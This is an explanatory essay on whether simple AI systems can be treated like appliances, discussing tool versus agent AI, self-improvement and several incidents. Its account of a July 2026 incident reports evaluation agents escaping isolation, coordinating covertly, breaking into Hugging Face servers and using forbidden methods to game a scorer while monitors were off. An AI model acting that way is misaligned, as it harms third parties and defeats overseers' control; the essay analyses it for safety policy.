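# Simple AI Systems as Appliances, and the Line Between a Tool and a Self-Improving Agent

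## The toaster comparison and the background to it

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much caution a simple AI system calls for. Before selling a toaster, its maker has to make sure that it will not electrocute anyone or start a fire in ordinary use. After that, nobody monitors the toaster or asks what it might turn into, because its behavior will not change. A program that sorts spam or plays chess seems similar to a toaster, since it does one job within tested limits. Does such a program need more caution than a toaster does? If not, at what point would a more capable program need more?

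One view is that ordinary product safety is enough until a system improves itself, meaning that it makes a lasting change to itself or its successor that raises its capability. The objection is that a system might pass this point before anyone noticed, so the precautions have to come earlier. Toasters had come up in this debate by 2001, though for a rather different purpose.

### The toaster in 2001

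Eliezer Yudkowsky used the toaster comparison in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the problem of building AI whose actions benefit people on the whole. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Films had taught the public to picture AIs as resentful humans. He thought the other popular picture, of an AI as a "machine" that behaves like Windows 98, was even worse. The toaster stands for that second picture. He wrote that a toaster does not know it is a toaster, has no sense of its own purpose, and burns bread as readily as it toasts it. A true AI, in his view, could have complete access to its own source code, which would give it a degree of self-knowledge that no human has.

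The image appeared again six weeks later, in the questions and answers at the back of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work on the same subject. He wrote that a toaster oven sets fire to bread blindly, and "that's what makes a toaster oven a tool". He was answering the question of what happens if programmers build their own unnoticed prejudices into an AI, and he replied that a mind able to read its own code could find and remove them. In 2001, then, he treated the toaster's blindness as a defect and access to one's own code as partly a safety feature. The later comparison instead treats the toaster's inability to change itself as the reason nobody need worry about it.

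Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between tool-level and mind-level AI with the fact that the sky is blue. A tool-level AI stores the fact with no record of where it came from, and if it proves wrong, the programmers edit the entry, perhaps while the system is off. A mind-level AI treats the programmer's typed statement as evidence. It estimates how likely the programmer is to know about the sky and gives the claim a probability that it can later check for itself. If the programmer says the next day that the sky is purple at night, the tool-level AI needs another edit, while the mind-level AI can infer that its first belief rested only on the programmer's word, that the programmer has since noticed a mistake, and that the new statement should override the old one.

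This matters for safety when it applies to goals rather than facts. Yudkowsky imagined a self-modifying AI in a car factory whose highest goal, which it holds as absolute, is to paint cars green. The factory then decides on red. The AI predicts that with a new goal it would paint cars red, which is worse by its current goal, so it resists the change, though without malice. His remedy was to give such a system goals that it holds with less than certainty and understands as having come from fallible people, so that it treats a correction as information. A tool-level paint sprayer doesn't need this because somebody can just change the setting.

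In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised that a commercial developer needs safeguards in proportion to the system's ability to improve itself, its present and expected intelligence, and the computing power behind it. He described all the AI of 2001 as tool-level, making no independent decisions that could harm or benefit people, but he did not claim that an AI which cannot improve itself is harmless. He thought too wary a morality would be a nuisance in a tool-level product, for example if a data-mining system argued with the chief executive about layoffs. As of April 2001, he thought no given commercial system was likely to threaten humanity, but he pointed out that commercial AIs were getting smarter.

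He asked for "forwards compatibility", a design that leaves room for safeguards the system does not yet need. The short introduction compares this with the Y2K bug. Storing the year with four digits is trivial if the programmer thinks of it in advance, but very costly to add afterwards. For companies that seriously expected their project to surpass human ability, he recommended putting in each structural safeguard one step before the stage that requires it. This recommendation, which appears in the same pages as the toaster comparison, already outlines the precautionary reply.

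### The argument as people now put it

The following is a reconstruction of the argument that a system without self-improvement needs only product safety. A toaster can cause only a few kinds of harm, and these don't change, so its maker can list them and test for them before sale. Advanced AI is different because it might turn itself into something that nobody tested. An AI system that cannot do this remains the system that was tested, so product safety is enough for it, as it is for a toaster.

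*Just an Artifact*, by Bryson and Kime, makes the related argument that the promises and threats of AI do not differ in kind from those of other products of human culture, such as factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. This is a good corrective to stories about robot conquest, but it gives limited support to the toaster comparison, since weapons and factories are artifacts too and few governments regulate them like kitchen goods. The argument is therefore compatible with heavy regulation of AI.

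*Advice for AI makers*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong from January 2010 or earlier, includes a brief dispute about self-improvement. The person who opened it wanted safety advice for a friend about to start programming an AI. One commenter said that the friend should study statistics and machine learning first if he wanted to build "useful-tool AI". If he wanted to build self-improving AI, he should not approach it as an AI project at all, and should go and learn fundamental mathematics and computer science. Another commenter objected, "Isn't every AI potentially a self-improving AI?" This commenter argued that a system would only need to come up with the idea of building another AI to do its job better, though that probably requires some minimum of intelligence.

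The reply to the objection used the example of a chess program, which can only move pieces on a virtual board and considers only consequences that are positions in the game, so it cannot choose to build a better chess program. Somebody else pointed out that a good chess program would make use of the opponent's past games and psychology, and would keep track of its own thinking time. The commenter who had raised the objection expected the line to blur as specialised programs adopted more general techniques. These were all opinions, and in 2010 there was little evidence to set against them. The strength of the objection depends on how developers build AI systems, which has changed a good deal since then.

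### Training, weights and scaffolds

A simple spam filter might hold a number, called a **weight**, for each word, such as 2.0 for "lottery" and −1.5 for "meeting". It adds up the weights of the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is above 1. The weights are set by **training** rather than by hand. In training, the program runs through thousands of messages that people have already labelled. A message with both words scores 0.5, so the filter would send it to the inbox. If the message was labelled as spam, the training procedure raises both weights a little so that similar messages score higher. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error and *η* sets the size of the step. When errors are rare enough, training stops and the filter goes into use with its current weights. A model whose weights do not change while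 it is in use is a fixed-weight model.

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is made in the same basic way but on a much larger scale. It has billions of weights or more. It is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text, then trained further to give useful answers. Programmers don't write the weights, and mostly can't say what a particular weight is for. In most commercial language models the weights are also fixed, so they don't change during a conversation, only when the developer trains a new version.

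By itself, such a model takes in text, puts out text and stops. The software around it, its **scaffold**, can turn that text into actions and return the results to the model. Suppose someone asks for a repair to a faulty program. The scaffold passes the request to the model, which puts out a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The model puts out a correction, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. In this arrangement the model works as an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. With the same weights and no scaffold, it would only offer advice in a chat window. It would then be working as a tool, whose output a person may act on or ignore.

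**Capability** is what a system is able to do, and **autonomy** is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. A system can have much of one and little of the other. Yudkowsky's standard example of goal-oriented behaviour is a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. It may control the temperature of a house for years without anyone's approval, so it has plenty of autonomy but almost no capability. A modern chess engine can beat every human player but does nothing until somebody starts a game. To improve itself without supervision, a system would need a good deal of both, meaning skill at AI engineering and enough freedom to use it. Its autonomy can change in an afternoon if someone gives the model a new scaffold or wider permissions, without any change to the weights the developer tested.

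Yudkowsky's 2001 distinction between tool-level and mind-level AI fits a language model badly. The knowledge in the model's weights resembles that of the tool-level AI, since it includes the fact that the sky is blue but no dependable record of who said so. The model is harder to correct than Yudkowsky's tool because it has no single entry to edit. Within a conversation, it can behave more like the mind-level AI. If a user writes that the sky is purple at night, the model may revise its answer or express doubt, but its weights stay the same after the conversation ends.

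Access to source code, Yudkowsky's mark of the true AI, has also split into separate abilities. An agent that writes software can read and rewrite the code of its own scaffold if someone lets it, and it can write the program that will train the next model. It can do both with almost no insight into its own weights, where most of its ability lies. Yudkowsky expected a mind that would improve itself by understanding itself. Because present systems can contribute to improvement with very little self-understanding, a lack of self-knowledge is no longer good evidence that a system is an appliance like a toaster.

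### From Good's machine to the seed AI

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might improve machines without limit in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

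Good's machine does not have to alter itself, since designing a successor is enough. His argument concerns a machine that already outdoes the best human engineers, so it does not apply to a spam filter. It also leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and an intelligence explosion depends on that.

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a "seed AI" as a system capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each gain also raises its ability to make further gains. Such a system could learn to be intelligent without reaching the human level first. If a seed AI is possible, knowing that a system is simple is not enough to classify it as a tool, because it also matters whether the system can improve itself in this way.

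*Creating Friendly AI* argues that designers should plan for this possibility, and uses a toll bridge to explain why. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In AI, the accountant's kind of caution means assuming that runaway improvement requires nearly human intelligence to begin with. The engineer's kind means assuming that a self-modifying system with no general intelligence might set it off. Yudkowsky wanted designers to work to the engineer's assumption, whatever its probability, though he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. He admitted that an engineer can make assumptions so conservative that no design could meet them. Much of the disagreement over toasters comes from the difference between predicting what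 will probably happen and deciding what a design should withstand. Those who take the engineer's approach still need to explain what the extra precautions would cost and who would pay for them.

In late 2026, most AI in use is still narrow software, such as spam filters, fraud checks, route planners and film recommenders, and the firms that sell it can fairly ask why rules written for self-improving machines should apply to them. Companies that build AI say that agents do much of their coding, and some of that code goes into making the next generation of models. Both kinds of product can run on the same model. An insurer may use it behind a form that sorts claims, while the developer runs the same weights in a scaffold with a code repository and many processors. An inspector who tested the claims form would learn very little about the developer's system.

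## The argument that a simple AI system is only an appliance

An appliance, such as a toaster, is a device with a fixed function and harms that its maker can test for before sale. The argument that a simple AI system is one too has four premises:

1. **Fixed function:** the system does one job.
2. **Stable capability:** what the system is able to do does not increase after release.
3. **Listable harms:** because the job and the capability stay the same, the maker can list the ways the system might hurt someone and test for them beforehand.
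4. **Adequate remedies:** product safety rules deal with such harms before sale, and liability, which makes a maker pay for the damage a defective product does, deals with the rest.

Self-improvement matters to the argument only because a self-improving system would not have stable capability. But most of the argument's problems come from the inference in the premise about listable harms, marked by the word "because". That inference could fail even for a system that never changes.

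### The best case for each premise

The claim that an AI system has a fixed function is most plausible when it is about the installed system rather than the model inside it. A large language model can do thousands of jobs, but an insurer that uses one to sort claims can accept five labels from it and discard any other output. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives nuclear reactor control as another example of this kind of restriction. Parts of that job need faster reactions than people have, so engineers build narrow automatic tools for those parts and leave people in control of the whole.

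Software's capability is more stable than a toaster's. A toaster's heating element wears out with age, but a file of weights does not, and the maker can check that any installed copy matches the tested one bit for bit.

The harms a program could cause can sometimes be listed even when it has a large number of possible behaviors. There are far more possible chess games than anyone could test, but every output of a chess engine is a legal move, so nobody needs to test each game to rule out harms such as fire. Where outputs are less constrained, statistics can help. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 5 percent when *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 3,000. A maker who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, as long as the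 trials resemble real use.

Simplicity makes such testing easier. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scoring. Most relied on decades-old statistical formulas with a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate every condition in which a more complex model will be used.

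The argument that remedies are adequate is mostly historical. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and mining, in which firms once competed by cutting safety. Firms could do this while other people bore the cost of accidents, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves. Self-driving cars are a recent example. Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which leads on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the companies' different fortunes to their safety practices, though their sample is only four companies, including Tesla. Still, regulators and the market punished bad engineering here without needing a theory of machine intelligence.

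### What "normal technology" does and doesn't support

Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support the toaster comparison. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. But they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, so their case does not depend on those capabilities staying the same.

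The argument rests on a distinction between capability and power, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. On this view, people can stop a very capable system from gaining dangerous power, and organisations have familiar ways of doing so. They can give a program only the access its task requires, which computer security specialists call least privilege. They can also make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when some measurement passes a set limit.

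Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about the fear of a disastrously literal AI. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision. They extend this argument to an AI that behaves well in tests and badly later, calling deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Narayanan restates this view in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and stresses the "big gap between models and products", which gives people time to impose controls before a new ability is put to use.

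This defense of adequate remedies uses the term very broadly. It counts the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements of the European Union's AI Act as remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend comparing AI accidents to nuclear power accidents, and a reactor is plainly not an appliance, though it may be normal technology.

### The premises tried on seven systems

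The table applies the premises to some ordinary products and to a language model with tools. The entries for the spam filter, chess engine, route planner and trading program are for versions that do not learn after release.

| System | Fixed function? | Stable capability? | Listable harms? | Adequate remedies? | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Learning thermostat | Yes | No, it learns the household's habits | Yes, if it has hard temperature limits | Yes | Stable capability |
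| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly lost or unwanted mail | Yes | None |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Only in part, since effects depend on how many drivers use it | In part, since harm is hard to trace | Listable harms |
| Trading program | Yes | Yes | No, since effects depend on the market and the installation | Only with special market rules | Listable harms |
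| Large fixed-weight language model with tools | No | The weights are stable, the whole system is not | No | No | Fixed function |

The thermostat and route planner rows don't fit the argument. A learning thermostat gets better at its job after release, which breaks the premise that is supposed to matter most, stable capability. It is still safe if its maker sets hard limits on the temperature and tests the extremes, because learning can't take it past them. The route planner never changes, but its maker can't list its effects by testing one copy. If it sends five thousand cars down the same side street one morning to avoid a jam, it creates a new jam, perhaps outside a school, which a test with a single car wouldn't reveal. So stable capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to list a system's harms. What the system's outputs can affect once it is in use matters much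 more.

Testing can also miss the harms of a narrow product used one patient at a time. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. The tests therefore included information that hospitals would not have when they needed the prediction. Thousands more tests of the same kind would only have made Epic more confident in an incorrect accuracy figure.

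The maker of a general language model can't even begin to list its harms at the point of sale. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to obtain someone's password, to explain why. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user works in marketing or fraud, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse, and would put most of the defence in email filters and browser warnings instead. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the maker can remove the product's harms by testing it before sale.

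Tools further increase the number of things a system can do. An agent that picks one of ten commands at each of thirty steps can choose among 10³⁰ sequences. A chess engine also has an enormous number of possible move sequences, but none of them deletes a file or sends money.

The assumption that remedies are adequate fails where nobody can trace a harm to its cause, because liability is then of little use to the victim. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault. Recommendation algorithms on social media also have fixed, narrow jobs, and people blame them for many social ills, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the research remains inconclusive and that regulators have been slow to act.

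### Simple, unable to improve itself, and harmless

A toaster is simple, cannot improve itself, and does no harm in ordinary use. Each of these properties can occur without the others, but comparing a simple AI system to a toaster encourages people to treat them as one.

AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess, learned to play better than humans within hours by playing against itself. In a fairly plain sense it improved itself, but it was harmless because it could use its new skill only to play board games. A formula that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment may be simple enough to print on a page and will never improve itself, but a wrong score could contribute to a family losing a child.

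Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, is the standard example of a simple program doing damage on a large scale. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order. Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the market. A technician copied the code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had already filled the customer's request.

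On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading program sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars.

This program didn't learn or pursue a goal of its own, and most people wouldn't call it AI. It did the damage because it was connected directly to the market and worked much faster than staff could diagnose the fault. Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. A test of the new code on a correctly prepared server would have found nothing wrong.

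### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Knight's program was simple and static. In July 2026 a far more capable system caused a serious incident, also apparently without improving itself. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

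The test measured how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet. Many had tasks that were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

They could discuss them because some agents, stuck on their tasks, had found a way to leave messages for others. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's own monitoring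 raised the alert that led OpenAI to the cause.

No person had told the agents to do any of this. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. They had worked out the answers using a forbidden method and expected the scorer to disqualify them. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as outside their task. Most joined anyway, although some declined. The scorer did not check how they had obtained the answers, so the break-in gained them nothing. METR's figures are estimates. AI agents did much of the transcript reading, and METR reports that they made errors which the researchers took some time to notice.

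The intrusion took place during evaluations, which measure a model rather than train it. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI does not mention any change to either model's weights during the attack, but it does not explicitly say that they stayed the same.

The research model had changed before July. In training runs in May and June, agents had already found unauthorised ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Rates of elaborate cheating rose during one of the runs that produced the model. OpenAI says the training then reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in July. OpenAI's own training procedure made these changes, which OpenAI did not want. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose.

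The agents' knowledge and access grew in July. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, along with tools and login details. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Someone who counts the whole group and its message board as one system could call this a form of self-improvement. But the agents did not need better models to break in, so a safety rule that applied only when a model's weights changed would not have helped. The incident also shows that a system's capability can change even when every component is a fixed-weight model.

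### Catastrophe without self-improvement

A commenter made the same general point before the incident, in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2015. The commenter wrote that an AI would not have to improve itself to cause human extinction. It might be "just 200 IQ Stuxnet" (Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges) and attack the infrastructure people depend on. The commenter also thought such a system might well come first, since people would have to build a self-improving AI on top of a clever one that did not improve itself. On that view, preventing the simpler danger was more urgent.

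Another participant objected that anything smarter than the human researchers in the field could improve itself. This may be true, but it doesn't make the appliance argument sound. Somebody replied in the same discussion that a system might be able to improve itself and still kill people without ever doing so. If the objection is right, it also means that a very capable system isn't the kind of system the toaster comparison was about.

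Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that capable AIs would often have reasons not to improve themselves, but he calls self-improvement "just one of many paths" to catastrophe. Without it, he writes, an AI might still hack, deceive people for its own ends or control weapons, and people might use one for bioterrorism. He thinks even AIs short of superintelligence could pose dangers on the scale of nuclear war or a pandemic. If self-improvement is less likely than people assume, he wants regulators to give more attention to these other risks.

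The July break-in supports only part of this. It shows that agents can use their existing abilities to carry out a serious attack that no person directed, but such an attack falls far short of a pandemic or a war. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path, and that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could end human civilisation. But they accept that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control once they are widely used or connected to important decisions. Either point is enough to show that a system that cannot improve itself is not necessarily harmless.

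### Are these just engineering failures?

A defender can reply that Knight's loss and the Hugging Face break-in both came from poor testing and careless control of access, which engineers know how to fix. At Knight, someone should have checked the eighth server, and a simple limit on total orders could have stopped the program within seconds. Knight's loss also fell mainly on the firm that made the mistake, which is much how liability is supposed to work.

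OpenAI's findings give the reply some support in the harder case too. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

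These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them afterwards and tested its own safeguards. It had also improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior, using what it learned from the incident. And a hundredfold drop goes less far than it sounds when a company runs agents in such numbers. If one agent in fifty would misbehave, the improved rate is one in five thousand, which still leaves six in a batch of thirty thousand. (These rates are only for illustration.)

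OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining security flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI had warnings in late May, when an internal team noticed both the messages and the unauthorised internet access, and again on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using the improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This may be ordinary organisational failure, as Knight's 97 unread emails suggest, but if so, the defender can't assume that ordinary organisations will apply the fix in time.

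The incident counts most against the idea that systems earn access gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail early tests, before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The research model did fail an early test, and OpenAI then restricted its weights and delayed other training, which fits their account of how firms respond. But during the test itself, the agents had already taken access that nobody had granted them and broken into another company. Product safety depends on the testing being safe. A toaster that catches fire in the laboratory may ruin a bench, but it won't damage other people's property across town.

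Even if the reply is right that engineering can fix all this, the engineering required is well beyond what an appliance such as a toaster needs. OpenAI now requires monitors on every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The engineering reply may answer the claim that such systems are uncontrollable, but it cannot show that they need only product safety, because the appliance argument was meant to show that precautions like this continuous supervision are unnecessary.

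### Which systems the argument covers

The argument works for a system whose worst output would do only minor harm where it is installed, even if many copies fail at once. A chess engine qualifies, as does a thermostat with hard limits, whether or not it learns. So does a spam filter for personal mail, provided it moves suspicious messages to a folder where the owner can find them. Systems like these make up much of the software that people call AI, and it would be silly to ask their makers to take the precautions that OpenAI has adopted.

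The argument does not cover trading programs, sepsis predictors or the formulas officials use to score families. The makers of these systems don't need a plan for runaway self-improvement, but they do need rules suited to the harm each system can do in its field. The argument also does not cover a language model that works as an agent with broad access, even if its weights are fixed.

The insurer's claims sorter shows how easily a system can stop being an appliance. While the model can only attach one of five labels, which an employee then reviews, the insurer may reasonably treat it as office equipment. If the insurer later lets the labels trigger payments and refusals automatically, the same model can leave thousands of people without money they are owed. The insurer would then have to examine the possible harms again, even though the model had not improved.

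## What separates a tool from an agent, and whether tools stay tools

When the insurer lets the labels trigger payments, the model does the same sorting as before, but no person decides what to do with the result. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this difference to separate tools from agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. He complained that the Institute assumed, with almost no argument, that any AI of general human ability would be an agent.

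### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky described tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P.

His main example was Google Maps. Suppose someone asks it for the fastest way to the airport, and it finds that the motorway would take 34 minutes, the ring road 38 and the town centre 51. The possible actions are routes, P is how early the user arrives, and D is the map together with current traffic reports. The program displays the motorway route and the alternatives. The user may pick the ring road instead, change the settings and search again, or stay at home. A driverless car could run the same calculation and then drive the motorway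 route.

Karnofsky thought a tool was safer both because the user had a chance to refuse and because he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people. An agent that has to bring about a result might gain by deception, but Google Maps finds the highest-scoring route and describes it. It has no instruction to make anyone's journey short. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program wants something. A tool might still misread a question and rank a poor answer first.

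He believed nearly all software could run this way. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. If programmers can separate the step that calculates from the step that acts, they can have the software report its result instead of acting on it.

Some people objected that a system might have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can suggest collecting it and leave the collecting to people. They might later drop the approval step for kinds of collection that had proved safe.

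Karnofsky had discussed the Google Maps example a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. He remarked that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you somehow hook the car up to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

### A test based on cause and effect

Karnofsky's definition is easy to apply when a programmer has written the two steps separately, but harder to apply to a neural network, in which nobody can point to P or to a list of scored actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) relies on experiments instead, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm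 that sets its prices to maximise profit counts as one because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

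Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will choose left to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse built to turn right would have done equally well on the old ice, but it would keep turning right on the new ice. Kenton and colleagues count the real mouse as an agent because it adapts.

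Similar experiments can show which outcomes are an agent's goals and which are only means to them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, changes to the ice stop affecting its choice, so its position is only a means. But the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location when the experimenter removes every further consequence of getting the cheese, so the cheese is a goal.

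Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, though the training process is. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Once training ends, the program's policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt if its actions start having different effects. The training process does adapt, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

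A fixed-weight language model in a scaffold is hard to classify. Suppose it reads that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, so it picks a different command. Its policy has adapted if the policy includes what the model has read, but not if that text is just input to an unchanging policy.

### Thermostats, route planners and calculators

The question of what to count as part of the system also arises with devices as simple as a thermostat. A thermostat compares no options, so it lacks the calculation in Karnofsky's definition, although it switches the heating on by itself. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone replacing the heater with a machine that cools. The thermostat would keep switching the machine on in a cold room, so by their test the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat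 together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

A route planner is a tool by Karnofsky's definition as long as it only displays routes. The causal test gives a mixed result. If a road closes and the closure appears in the data, the planner recommends another route, so it responds to where its routes would lead. But if drivers began doing the opposite of what it recommended, an ordinary planner would keep displaying the fastest route.

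The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such planners exist so that people will follow their routes, and calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. If the system includes those drivers, it carries out the routes it selects. If it also includes the company's engineers, who would soon notice drivers going against its routes and rewrite the program, it passes the causal test too.

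A pocket calculator does arithmetic and leaves any decision to its user. The same arithmetic could be part of a trading program that estimates the profit on every possible order and sends the best one. The arithmetic is still not an agent, but the whole program fits Karnofsky's definition of one. To pass the causal test, the program would also have to change its orders if their effects changed, for example if a fault turned purchases into sales. The old function that caused Knight Capital's trading losses would have failed this test, because its orders did not depend on what its earlier orders had done.

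Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, and they show how a bad choice can hide a risk. In one common training method, a critic component predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor component takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence its surroundings, because the critic's only goal is accuracy. But together the critic and actor influence their surroundings to get reward. A safety analysis should therefore treat anything that acts on a system's output without a person's decision as part of that system.

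### What a powerful planner would need inside

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a planner that only displays its plans might be the best design, and that leaving out self-modification would remove some difficulties. But he argued that a planner powerful enough to be worth building would have many of the same internal problems as an agent.

Karnofsky had sketched such a planner as a short program. It predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky identified four things the sketch doesn't explain: how the program knows what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without checking every one, and how it explains that plan to a person. An agent would need all but the last.

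Even Google Maps can't check every route. Fast methods skip most of them, and some return a route that is only close to the best. On harder problems, the plan depends heavily on the search method as well as on P, the quantity being maximized. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. To improve on human solutions to such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code before it displayed anything.

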